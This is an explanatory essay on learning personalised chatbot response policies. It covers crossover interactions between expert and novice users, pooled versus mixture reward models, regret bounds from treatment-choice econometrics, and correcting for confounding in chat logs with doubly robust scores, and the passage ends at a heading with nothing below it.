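# Learning personalised response policies without overfitting subgroups

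## What is a personalised response policy, and when can it beat one response for everyone?

A personalised response policy is a rule that an AI system uses to give different kinds of user different answers to the same request. For example, a chatbot might be able to answer a question tersely, in two or three dense sentences, or in detail, with the terms explained and the steps spelled out. Its developer can pick one style for everybody, or the system can use information about each user to give a chemist the terse answer and a schoolchild the detailed one.

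Developers have improved large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly by tuning them to the tastes of users overall. Research on tailoring them to individual users is newer. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that an expert and a beginner may want different answers to the same question, and that even one person's preferences change with the occasion. Much of the theory comes from medicine and economics, where an older version of the problem is deciding which patients should get which treatment.

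Part of the problem is statistical, since a system has to learn who wants what from limited, noisy evidence. Another part is arithmetic, which comes first because it limits what any amount of learning can achieve.

### Terms and symbols

A *response policy* maps a request and the system's information about the user to a response or a style of response. A *user type* is a group of users whom the policy treats alike. Users may state their type ("I'm a nurse"), or the system may infer it. Types are a compromise. Xie and colleagues describe the ideal as a separate policy for each user, but note that one person's interactions with a system are often too few to learn from, so it helps to pool data from people who share preferences.

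*Utility* is a number that measures how good a response is for a user. The *value* of a policy is the average utility users get under it. The *common response* is the single response that gives the highest average utility when everyone receives it. The *policy class* is the set of rules the developer permits, which might include rules that use stated expertise but exclude rules that use age. *Regret* is the value of the best policy in that class minus the value of the policy the system learned.

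In symbols, let $p_t$ be the share of users who belong to type $t$, and $u(t,a)$ the average utility that they get from response $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives type $t$ the response $\pi(t)$. Its value is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_t p_t\,u(t,\pi(t)),$$

and the regret of a learned policy $\hat\pi$, chosen from the class $\Pi$, is

$$R(\hat\pi)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi).$$

These formulas leave out the request to keep things short. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, give a fuller version, in which the policy uses a user's features and query to choose a prompt, meaning an instruction for the language model. The policy's value is the expected reward, such as a click, over users, queries, prompts and the sentences the model produces. Athey and Wager, in *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017), speak of "utilitarian" regret, a term that fits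 because a gain to one user cancels an equal loss to another.

### Experts and novices

Suppose that 70% of the chatbot's users are experts and 30% are novices, with these utilities on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Share of users | Terse answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Novices | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average over all users | | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Giving everyone terse answers yields $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.3=0.65$, and giving everyone detailed answers yields 0.63, so terse is the better single response. Giving experts terse answers and novices detailed ones yields $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.7=0.77$, so perfect tailoring adds 0.12. Experts already had the answers they like best, so the whole gain comes from novices, who are 30% of users and gain 0.4 each.

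Another possible rule gets the match backwards, giving experts detailed responses and novices terse ones. It yields 0.51, well below either uniform style, so a system that tailors badly can do more harm than one that doesn't tailor at all.

Regret depends on the policy class. With the same numbers, terse-for-all has zero regret if the developer permits only uniform rules, but a regret of 0.12 if rules can also depend on expertise.

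For any number of types and responses, the gain from tailoring is the average of each type's best value minus the best single average:

$$G=\sum_t p_t\max_a u(t,a)\;-\;\max_a\sum_t p_t\,u(t,a).$$

The gain from personalising depends on the mix of users as well as on their tastes. With the utilities in the table and an expert share of $q$, the common response is terse when $q$ is above two thirds, and the gain is $0.4(1-q)$. When $q$ is below two thirds, the common response is detailed and the gain is $0.2q$. The gain therefore peaks at about 0.13 when $q$ is two thirds, where the two uniform styles tie, and falls to 0.02 when 95% of users are experts.

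In health economics, Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, call this quantity the expected value of individualised care, which is what would be gained if physicians knew each patient's preferences and chose accordingly. They estimate it at about $70 million a year for 65-year-old prostate cancer patients in the United States, compared with $0.7 million for finding out which treatment is cost-effective on average. Like the 0.12, the $70 million is a potential gain that assumes physicians know the preferences. Almost all of it disappeared when the decision ignored treatment costs, as can happen under insurance.

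The second term of the formula is easy to neglect when reading experiments. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 participants put 1,270 queries to a chatbot and rated two answers to each, a baseline and one adapted to the expertise the participant had reported. Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the baseline and 4.36 for the adapted answers. The improvement is sizeable, but it isn't $G$, because the baseline wasn't necessarily the best common response. Participants called themselves novices on 651 of the queries and experts on only 45, so answering everybody as a novice might have captured a good part of the improvement without tailoring.

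### Why types must disagree about which response is best

Write $a^*$ for the common response. The formula for the gain then becomes

$$G=\sum_t p_t\Big[\max_a u(t,a)-u(t,a^*)\Big].$$

Each bracket is what one type loses by getting the common response instead of its own best response. No bracket can be negative, so the sum is zero exactly when $a^*$ is a best response for every type. Tailoring can help only if there is a *crossover interaction*, which is a difference between types large enough that the best response for one is not the best for another. Clinical trial statisticians call this a qualitative interaction or, as in *Quint*, a "disordinal" one.

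A difference in how strongly types prefer a response isn't enough to make tailoring worthwhile. If the novices' utilities are changed to 0.75 for terse answers and 0.05 for detailed ones, novices care far more than experts about the choice (a gap of 0.70 against 0.20), and a statistician would find a large difference between the types. But terse answers are best for both types, so tailoring gains nothing.

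Research on teaching suggests that the crossover in the table is realistic. *Expertise reversal* is the finding that help that benefits beginners can hinder people who already know the subject. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes a series of studies in which readers with little background understood more from elaborated text, while readers with enough background understood more from less elaborated text. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, they found that learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with high-support teaching, and those with much prior knowledge did 0.428 better with low support. These results measure learning, which may differ from what people say they like.

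However, length may be the wrong thing to vary. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) recommends short answers even for novices, with no jargon and the basic concepts explained. For experts, it recommends dense answers that start with the conclusion and skip the basics. "Detailed" in the table is best read as "explains the basics", not necessarily "long".

### From comparisons to rewards

Nobody observes a utility of 0.8. What developers usually collect is comparisons: a person sees two responses and picks the better one. The *Bradley-Terry model* turns such choices into numbers. It gives every response $a$ a reward $r(a)$ and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

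$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. A *reward model* is trained on human comparisons to give each response a reward. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of $\log(1+e^{-(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected}))})$ over the comparisons. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

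A single reward model can rank the wrong common response first when users disagree. Suppose that every user in the example picks the style with the higher utility. Then 70% of comparisons favour terse answers, and the model's fitted reward for terse answers is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. Terse is the right common response here. But if the novices' utility from terse answers were 0.1 instead of 0.3, giving everyone terse answers would have an average utility of 0.59, and giving everyone detailed answers would be better, at 0.63. Users would still make the same picks, so the data would be identical. The reward model would still rank terse first, because the comparisons show which style each user prefers, but not by how much.

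*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled comparisons removes this information from the chatbot's responses, even though the minority who need the grants badly need to know about them.

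They also prove the general result that the pooled model ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the other candidates. With two responses and users who always pick their favourite, this is majority rule. With many responses, it tends to favour compromises that few people object to over answers that some love and others hate, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the fit converges to the Borda ranking even with infinitely many samples, so more data of the same kind won't help.

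Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking does match average utility if people's disagreements scatter around the average in the same way for every response. Win rates also contain some information about how strong preferences are, because real users are noisy and pick the "wrong" response more often when their preference is weak. But Halpern and colleagues point out that two populations can produce the same win rates and still differ in average utility, unless the chance of preferring a response rises linearly with the gap in utility.

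An obvious remedy is to fit several reward models. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each hidden subgroup, and proves that a single model, however flexible, has an irreducible prediction error that grows as the subgroups' preferences diverge. That error does not measure the gain from tailoring responses. If one subgroup prefers terse answers 95% of the time and another 60%, a single model mispredicts both rates, but both subgroups should still get terse answers.

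With a separate model for each type of person, a developer can write the tailored rule knowing only how each type ranks the responses, which comparisons can show. Choosing a common response requires weighing one type's loss against another's gain. However, each separate model learns from fewer people. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe this as a trade-off between bias, from forcing different people into one model, and variance, from estimating each model on less data.

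### Overfitting a subgroup

Variance can make tailoring harmful. To *overfit a subgroup* is to act on a difference between types that is only noise in the data. Suppose novices also prefer terse answers, 60% of the time, and the developer has nine independent comparisons from them. There is about a 27% chance that five or more of the nine will favour detailed answers. If that happens, the data will appear to show a crossover, and a system that follows the majority within each type will give novices the detailed answer, leaving them worse off than if it had ignored their type. This risk falls as data accumulate, but more slowly for policy classes with finer types, because they have more small groups in which the error can occur.

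### The parallel with medicine, and where it first breaks

A *treatment rule*, which assigns treatments based on patient characteristics, is the medical counterpart of a response policy, and nearly the same definitions apply to both. A rule's value is the average outcome if the whole population followed it. The natural comparison, as *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Personalized Medicine With Software* describes, is with business as usual, which may mean giving everyone the treatment that did best in the published trial.

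*Optimal individualized decision rules from a multi-arm trial* studies how often British blood donors should give blood. For male donors, the trial compared only three options, intervals of 8, 10 and 12 weeks. With so few options, researchers can try each on a large group and compare the averages. Even then, the best uniform rule for men depended on how the researchers defined utility. Of the five utility settings they tried, four favoured 8 weeks and one favoured 10.

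Halpern and colleagues call the space of possible text responses "effectively unbounded". Almost every possible response has no data, let alone data for each type of user. Kiyohara and colleagues found that standard methods, which treat every candidate prompt as a separate option, become unreliable when there are many prompts. Their method shares feedback between prompts that lead to similar sentences.

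Adding response styles can also change the gain from tailoring. Suppose the example has a third style, a terse answer followed by a short explanation of the basics, which gives both types 0.75. The best uniform policy is then to give everyone the new style, which yields 0.75. The best tailored policy, terse for experts and the new style for novices, yields 0.785, so the gain from tailoring falls from 0.12 to 0.035. A single reward model could easily still rank terse answers above the new style. If users always pick the style they prefer and every pair of styles comes up equally often, terse answers win 70% of their comparisons and the new style wins 65%.

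## How much is lost when the rule is learned from limited data?

In the expert-and-novice example the utilities were known, but in practice a developer has to estimate them. The cleanest way is to run an experiment in which users are shown different responses at random, record how satisfied they are, and choose a rule from the results. The chosen rule will usually be somewhat worse than the best one. Economists studying treatment choice call this shortfall regret, and have worked out how it depends on the number of people in the experiment and the flexibility of the rules.

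### Picking the winner for each type

*Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004) studies the most obvious method. A planner gives people with the same characteristics whichever treatment had the better average result among such people in the experiment, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Manski calls this a conditional empirical success rule.

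Manski judged such rules by their maximum regret, which is the expected regret in whichever population is least favourable to the rule. The planner doesn't know the true population, so a guarantee has to cover all of them. For two responses, $a$ and $b$, and outcomes between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

$$\text{maximum regret}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\sqrt e}\sum_t p_t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{t,a}}+\frac{1}{n_{t,b}}},$$

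where $n_{t,a}$ is the number of users of type $t$ who received response $a$ in the experiment. The square root has the same form as the standard error of a difference between two averages, so the bound is roughly a statement about how precisely the experiment measures each type's preference.

### Twenty types, then five

Suppose a chatbot's developer recruits 2,000 users, 100 from each of 20 types. Half of each type get terse answers and half get detailed ones, and each user reports being satisfied (1) or not (0). If about half of the users are satisfied, the standard deviation of the outcome is 0.5. The estimated difference in satisfaction between the two styles then has a standard error of $0.5\sqrt{1/50+1/50}=0.1$ for each type.

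If 55% of users of a type would be satisfied with one style and 45% with the other, the true gap is 0.1, or one standard error. The experiment will favour the worse style about 16% of the time. If all 20 types have gaps of this size, about three will end up with the worse style, and the average loss across users is $0.16\times0.1=0.016$.

Now suppose the developer sorts the same 2,000 users into five types. Each type has 200 users per style, and the standard error falls to 0.05. A gap of 0.1 is two standard errors, so the developer picks the wrong style only 2.3% of the time.

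| True gap in every type | Wrong choices, 20 types | Average loss, 20 types | Wrong choices, 5 types | Average loss, 5 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42% | 0.008 | 34% | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 0.015 | 16% | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 16% | 0.016 | 2.3% | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 0.005 | under 0.01% | under 0.001 |

Mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, but each one loses more, so the worst case is an intermediate gap, where the loss is about 0.017 for 20 types and half that for five. Manski's bound gives 0.061 and 0.030, which are about 3.5 times these losses, but the ratio between the two designs is right.

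The developer may not notice the loss, because a rule tends to look better than it is on the data used to choose it. Suppose that no type prefers either style. Each type's estimated difference is then only noise, with a standard error of 0.1. A rule that picks whichever style looks better for each type will seem to beat terse-for-all by $0.1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.04$ on average, or four extra satisfied users per hundred. With five types, the illusory gain is about 0.02.

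In that case, tailoring neither helps nor hurts. But if all 20 types actually prefer terse answers by 0.05, choosing the style that looks better for each type gives detailed answers to about 31% of them and does 0.015 worse than terse-for-all. The tailored rule will still look better than terse-for-all on the developer's own data, by 0.02 on average.

### How finely to divide users

These numbers are a reason for caution about fine types, but fine types do better on maximum regret even with very little data. A rule that ignores types can lose as much as 0.5, which happens when half of the types are satisfied only by terse answers and the other half only by detailed ones. Manski's bound on the maximum regret of the rule with 20 types is 0.43 even if the experiment has only 40 users, one per type and style, so by this criterion that is enough data to justify treating the 20 types separately.

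Manski's lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, report the economist Jörg Stoye's result that if the planner assumes nothing about how types resemble each other, minimising maximum regret means learning about each type only from its own members, however few there are. Stoye took this as a sign that something was wrong with the criterion, since medical researchers interested in race would hardly ignore everything they had learned from white patients when treating black patients. The problem becomes extreme with a continuous characteristic such as exact age, because almost no future patient matches anyone in the trial. A rule that ignores the data altogether then does as well as any other by this criterion.

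Stoye later showed that assuming types are similar enough removes the paradox. The best rule by the same criterion ignores types if their average outcomes can differ by no more than a small threshold, and treats every type separately if they can differ by more than a second, higher threshold. Both thresholds fall as the experiment grows, so more data justify finer distinctions between types.

### Choosing among whole rules

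*Who should be treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2017; published in *Econometrica* in 2018) takes another approach, which is to limit the rules the planner can choose from. In its method, *empirical welfare maximisation*, the planner specifies a policy class, uses the experiment to estimate the value of every rule in it, and adopts the rule with the highest estimate. Regret is measured against the best rule in the class, so more complicated rules outside it don't count.

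The estimate for a rule $\pi$ is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}\,Y_i}{e_i}.$$

$X_i$ stands for what the developer knows about user $i$, $A_i$ for the response the user received, and $Y_i$ for the user's satisfaction. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the experiment gave the user the response the rule would have given, and 0 otherwise. The denominator $e_i$ is the *propensity*, the probability that a user with the same characteristics would get the response user $i$ got. If a coin flip decides between two styles, about half of the users count towards any given rule, and each counts double. The same 2,000 users can be used to evaluate every rule in the class, including rules nobody has run. Manski's method is the special case in which the class contains every way of matching responses to a fixed list of types.

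In a finite sample, scoring satisfaction as 1 or 2 instead of 0 or 1 can change which rule comes out best under the formula, even though it shouldn't matter. This happens because the weights don't add up to exactly the same total for every rule. Kitagawa and Tetenov recommend subtracting the average outcome from every score first, which solves the problem.

Kitagawa and Tetenov tried the method on an American job training experiment with 11,204 adults, two thirds of whom were randomly chosen to be eligible for training and help with finding work. The rules could use only education and previous earnings. Making everyone eligible raised earnings over 30 months by an estimated $1,157 per person. The best rule with one cut-off for each characteristic raised them by $1,277, and the best rule with a straight-line boundary by $1,408. A much more flexible rule, which selected people wherever a smoothed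 estimate of the benefit was positive, raised them by $1,867. All of these estimates come from the same data used to choose the rules, so some of the improvement with flexibility may be illusory, as in the 20-type example. The 95% confidence interval for the straight-line rule, $592 to $2,225, includes all the other estimates.

### Where the square root comes from

Kitagawa and Tetenov measure a class's flexibility by its *VC dimension* $v$, the largest number of cases that the class can split in every possible way. If the developer permits any assignment of two styles to 20 types, $v$ is 20. If everyone must get the same style, $v$ is 1. The class of rules that compare a weighted sum of four characteristics with a cut-off has a VC dimension of 5, although such rules can distinguish far more than five kinds of user.

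Suppose that outcomes span a range of $M$ and that every user had a probability of at least $\kappa$ of getting each response. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that the expected regret of the learned rule $\hat\pi$ is at most

$$C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the population or the class.

The proof starts from the observation that the developer adopts $\hat\pi$ over the truly best rule $\pi^*$ only if its estimate is at least as high. If $\hat\pi$ is worse, the experiment must have overestimated $\hat\pi$, underestimated $\pi^*$, or both. It follows that

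$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le2\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\big|.$$

Regret is at most twice the largest estimation error anywhere in the class.

For a single rule, $\hat V$ is an average over $n$ users, and its error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. With many rules, the largest error is bigger because some rules do well by chance, but it grows slowly with the number of rules. By a standard inequality, the expected maximum of $N$ such errors is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors. Twenty types and two styles allow $2^{20}$ rules, about a million, but $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is only 5.3. With $v$ types there are $2^v$ rules, whose logarithm is proportional to $v$, so the largest error is of order $\sqrt{v/n}$.

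A class of cut-off rules contains infinitely many rules, but they can sort $n$ particular users in only a limited number of ways, and the VC dimension bounds that number. Kitagawa and Tetenov approximate the class with a series of finite sets of rules, each finer than the last, and add up the errors at each stage.

The factor $M/\kappa$ comes from dividing outcomes by propensities. If some users have only a 5% chance of getting a detailed answer, the few who get one receive large weights, and the bound is ten times as large as it would be if a coin flip decided who got one.

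In the chatbot example, $\sqrt{v/n}$ happens to equal the standard error of each type's estimated gap. With 2000 users, this is $\sqrt{20/2000}=0.1$ for 20 types and $\sqrt{5/2000}=0.05$ for 5 types. The error doubles with four times as many types and halves with four times as many users.

A cleverer method can't improve on this rate without further assumptions. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that when $n$ is at least $16v$, every method has a maximum regret of at least

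$$\tfrac12e^{-2\sqrt2}\,M\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}\approx0.03\,M\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}.$$

The proof uses a hard population with $v$ equally common types. Each type has a gap of $\sqrt{v/n}$ between the two responses, and a separate coin toss for each type decides which response is better. The experiment has too few people of each type to tell reliably which response that is. With 20 types and 2,000 users, the gap is 0.1, the size that led to 16% wrong choices above.

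### A good rule doesn't need a good model of every effect

Another way to learn a rule is to model how each kind of user reacts to each response and then follow the model's predictions. This can be harder than finding a good rule directly. When users are described in detail, few closely resemble each other, so estimates of the effect for each kind of user may converge much more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

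According to *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2018), a key insight of Kitagawa and Tetenov's work is that this slowness needn't carry over to the rule. A rule's value is an average over everyone, so noise in individual outcomes largely cancels. The choice for each user also depends only on which response is better. A developer who estimates a gap of 0.3 between two responses as 0.1 still picks the better one and loses nothing, and one who gets the direction of a 0.01 gap wrong loses very little.

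In the job-training data, the two approaches produced different rules. Kitagawa and Tetenov fitted a linear regression, which predicted that everybody would benefit, especially people with higher previous earnings. The straight-line rule with the highest estimated value favoured people with lower previous earnings. Given enough data, the two approaches will agree if the effects are linear. Otherwise, the regression's rule can remain worse however large the sample, while empirical welfare maximisation still converges on the best straight-line rule.

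All this assumes that the developer knows the propensities, as in a randomised experiment. When the developer has to estimate them, Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee generally weakens, but Athey and Wager recover the $\sqrt{v/n}$ rate for large samples by using doubly robust scores. These are effect estimates that stay consistent if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right.

### When regret falls faster

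The square-root bound describes the worst population for each sample size, and the gaps that cause the most regret get smaller as the experiment grows. A real population's gaps stay the same, so its regret can fall much faster. If the gap is 0.1 for all 20 types, recruiting 8,000 users instead of 2,000 cuts the average loss from 0.016 to 0.002, whereas the square-root rate would only halve it.

How fast regret falls depends mainly on how many users are nearly indifferent. Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that the share of people whose gap is below $s$ is at most $(s/\eta)^\alpha$ for small $s$. A large $\alpha$ means that few people are close to indifference. If the class also contains the best conceivable rule, maximum regret is of order

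$$\left(\frac vn\right)^{\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}},$$

and again they show that no method can achieve a faster rate under the same assumptions.

When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the bound shrinks at about the square-root rate, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts it by a factor of about 10. When gaps spread smoothly across zero, $\alpha$ is 1 and the exponent is two thirds, so the same increase cuts the bound by a factor of about 22. If nobody is near indifference, the exponent approaches 1 and the factor approaches 100.

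Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, calls these results mainly theoretical, because the planner computes the rule the same way for any $\alpha$. But they explain why regret falls at such different speeds in simulations. A developer who doesn't know how many users are near indifference can't count on the faster rate when planning an experiment.

### Ways to reduce the loss

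The simplest remedy is a smaller policy class. Merging 20 types into five reduced the loss from 0.016 to 0.002 at a gap of 0.1, but this assumes that the merged types agree. Suppose instead that each broad type combines three narrow types that prefer terse answers by 0.1 and one that prefers detailed answers by 0.1. The best rule for the five broad types gives everyone terse answers, so a quarter of users lose 0.1 each, an average loss of 0.025. Estimation error adds another 0.008, for a total of 0.033, about twice the loss from keeping the 20 types.

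So it helps to merge types that probably want the same thing. The developer should use earlier evidence to choose which types to merge, because grouping them by how they happened to respond in the experiment restores much of the flexibility that merging was meant to remove.

A complexity penalty lets the developer consider several classes at once. Kitagawa and Tetenov take the class as given and cite Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan on penalised welfare maximisation. The general approach is to find the best-looking rule in each class, subtract an amount that grows with the class's flexibility, and adopt the rule with the highest remaining score. One possible penalty is the gain that noise alone would produce. In the chatbot example this is $0.4\sqrt{v/n}$, or 0.04 for 20 types, 0.02 for five, and 0.009 for a common response. The 20-type rule would then have to look better than the best common response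 by more than 0.031. This is a fairly weak safeguard, because the 20-type rule will exceed that margin about half the time even if no type has a preference. A developer who wants to avoid needless tailoring needs a larger penalty.

The developer can also test the rule on fresh data by learning it from 1,000 users and estimating its value on the other 1,000. If no type has a preference, the 20-type rule will seem to gain about 0.056 on the first group but, on average, nothing on the second, because noise in the second group's data didn't affect which rule was chosen.

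Holding out users for the test leaves only 25 per type and style to learn from, so the developer picks the worse of two styles 24% of the time instead of 16% when their true gap is 0.1. If the learned rule departs from the common response for half of the types, the standard error of its measured gain is about 0.022, so even a true gain of 0.04 would be less than two standard errors from zero. Because the test measures the average, a rule can pass it and still give one type the wrong response.

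### What the bounds leave out

Regret is measured against the best rule in the policy class, so the bounds leave out whatever a developer loses by permitting only poor rules or testing only poor responses. Higbee (2023), in *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, reanalysed an experiment that offered households in rural Kenya a connection to the electrical grid at one of four prices. Higbee considered fifteen prices and bounded demand at the untested ones by assuming that demand falls as the price rises, and falls more slowly at higher prices. The resulting policy gave more than 97% of the population a price that the experiment had not tested. It's hard to think of an equally safe assumption about how users would react to an untested style of writing.

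The bounds also assume that future users come from the same population as the experiment's users. If only the mix of types changes, a rule that already gives every type its best response remains the best, but a restricted rule may not. In the expert-and-novice example, where the better uniform style changes when two thirds of users are experts, a developer who tests on 70% experts and then serves 60% will choose the wrong style even with unlimited data. Kitagawa and Tetenov propose weighting each person in the experiment by how common such people are in the target population relative to the sample. This works as long as the effects within each type stay the same.

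Adusumilli, Geiecke and Schilter (2020), in *Dynamically Optimal Treatment Allocation Using Reinforcement Learning*, consider a planner with a limited budget when people arrive one after another and the mix of people changes over time. Regret still falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ in most of their examples. But they assume that the policy doesn't affect who arrives, which is more plausible for people who have lost their jobs than for chatbot users, who can leave if they dislike the answers.

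Finally, the constants in the general bounds are too loose for choosing a sample size. Kitagawa and Tetenov's proof implies a $C$ of about 78, even with an unspecified constant in it set to 1. For 20 types and 2,000 users, this guarantees that regret will be at most about 16, on a scale where it can't exceed 1. Their lower bound is 0.003, and the true worst case is about 0.017.

For a fixed list of types, Manski's bound is far more useful. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, use it to choose sample sizes. The planner decides how much regret is tolerable and recruits enough people to guarantee that regret stays within that limit. Keeping maximum regret below 0.05 takes 74 users per type and style, or 2,960 users for 20 types and 740 for five. With 20 types, Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound would require nearly 200 million users for the same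 guarantee. For classes more complicated than a list of types, it would be better for a developer to simulate the experiment with plausible gaps and check how often the learned rule goes wrong.

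## How can a rule be learned from records in which responses were not assigned at random?

Randomised experiments like those in the previous section give some users worse answers, so they tend to be small. A popular chatbot's logs may contain millions of rated conversations, but the responses in them weren't assigned at random. They usually depended on something in the request, so the users who got terse answers may differ from those who got detailed ones.

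### Confounding in chat logs

A *confounder* is anything that influences both which response a user gets and how the user rates it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical expertise. Experts tend to ask about niche topics, so they get complex answers full of jargon, and they are also more inclined to like such answers.

Confounding can reverse a comparison. If the utilities in the expert-and-novice example are the shares of users who are satisfied, terse answers satisfy 80% of experts and 30% of novices, and detailed answers satisfy 60% and 70%. Novices make up 30% of all users. Suppose that experts ask more complicated questions, so the chatbot gives detailed answers to 80% of experts but only 30% of novices. Then 61% of the users who got detailed answers are satisfied, against 50% of those who got terse ones. Detailed answers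 look better by 11 percentage points, although giving everyone terse answers would satisfy 2 points more users than giving everyone detailed ones. Terse answers look worse because 60% of the people who got them were novices, who are less likely to be satisfied by them. Collecting more conversations in the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

If the log records expertise, the developer can compare the two styles separately among experts and among novices. If the chatbot chose the style using only the text of the request, it is enough to compare users who sent similar requests. The general condition is *unconfoundedness*, which means that among users with the same recorded characteristics, the response shown is unrelated to how they would have rated either response. This fails if the choice depended on something missing from the log, such as the chatbot's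 memory of earlier conversations. It also fails if users pick the model themselves. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) point out in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a reader who prefers concise prose may select a model known for it and then rate its answers more favourably.

A user's goal can cause problems for learning even when the log records it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on a public collection of human comparisons in which some raters judged how helpful a response was and others judged how harmless it was. The first group mostly asked for assistance, while the second tried to provoke bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels for how a rater with the other goal would judge each conversation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often goal and request matched in the training data, and gave their reward models each rater's goal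 as an input.

When goal and request always matched in training, the models did well on new matched examples, but their accuracy on mismatched ones fell to just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved when the training data mixed goals and requests. It also improved when the model had a separate output for each goal, especially if training discouraged the shared part of the model from encoding which goal a rater had. But without any mixing in the training data, no model design solved the problem with mismatched examples. Similarly, a chatbot that has only seen novices ask easy questions has little basis for predicting how they would like a hard one answered.

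### Two corrections and their combination

One way to correct for confounding is *outcome modelling*. The developer fits a model that predicts satisfaction from a user's characteristics and the response, then uses it to predict how satisfied each user would have been with each of the two responses. If the model is wrong about novices who get detailed answers, any rule based on it will rely on those wrong predictions.

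The other way is inverse-propensity weighting, which Kitagawa and Tetenov use. It divides each outcome by the probability of the response the user got. In the log above, an expert had a 20% chance of a terse answer and a novice a 70% chance, so each expert who got one counts 5 times and each novice about 1.4 times. This restores the 70/30 mix of experts and novices, and the weighted satisfaction rate is the correct 65%. But in an ordinary log the developer has to estimate these probabilities, and dividing by a small one magnifies any error in it.

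A *doubly robust score* combines the two. Call the responses 1 and 0. Let $\hat\mu_1(x)$ and $\hat\mu_0(x)$ be the predicted outcomes under each for a user with characteristics $x$, and $\hat e(x)$ the estimated probability that such a user gets response 1. User $i$, who got response $A_i$ and reported outcome $Y_i$, has the score

$$\hat\Gamma_i=\hat\mu_1(X_i)-\hat\mu_0(X_i)+\frac{A_i-\hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)\,(1-\hat e(X_i))}\,\big(Y_i-\hat\mu_{A_i}(X_i)\big).$$

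The first part is the outcome model's estimate of how much better response 1 is. The second part corrects this estimate using the gap between the user's actual and predicted outcomes, with a larger weight if the user got the rarer response.

Suppose the propensity is 0.8 and the predicted outcomes are 0.6 for response 1 and 0.5 for response 0. A user who got response 1 and reports satisfaction (an outcome of 1) has a score of

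$$0.6-0.5+\frac{0.2}{0.16}(1-0.6)=0.1+0.5=0.6.$$

Another user with the same characteristics got response 0 and also reports 1. This user's score is

$$0.6-0.5+\frac{-0.8}{0.16}(1-0.5)=0.1-2.5=-2.4.$$

The second score is negative because the user liked response 0 more than predicted, which is evidence against response 1. It is large in magnitude because only one in five such users got response 0, so this user represents five. A dissatisfied user would score $-0.65$ after response 1 and $2.6$ after response 0.

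Single scores are very noisy, but their average is informative. Suppose that the outcome model is wrong, and that the true satisfaction rates are 0.7 and 0.4. The four possible scores then average

$$0.8\,(0.7\times0.6-0.3\times0.65)+0.2\,(-0.4\times2.4+0.6\times2.6)=0.3,$$

which is the true difference, even though the outcome model alone would give 0.1. The correct propensity repaired the wrong outcome model. The reverse also works, because if the predicted outcomes are right, the prediction errors average zero and it doesn't matter how the formula weights them.

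### Overlap

*Overlap* is the condition that every relevant response was shown often enough to every kind of user. If the chatbot had given response 1 to 99% of the users above instead of 80%, a user who got response 0 would score $-49.9$ if they liked it and $50.1$ if they disliked it. The average would still be right in principle, but a few users would largely determine it.

When the outcome is equally noisy under both responses, the variance of a correct score is roughly proportional to $1/[e(1-e)]$, where $e$ is the propensity. A propensity of 0.8 requires about 1.6 times as many users as a coin flip for the same precision, and 0.99 requires about 25 times as many. If the chatbot always gives response 1 to users of a certain kind, the log contains no evidence about response 0 for them. Any estimate then depends entirely on how the outcome model extrapolates from other users.

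### Athey and Wager's procedure

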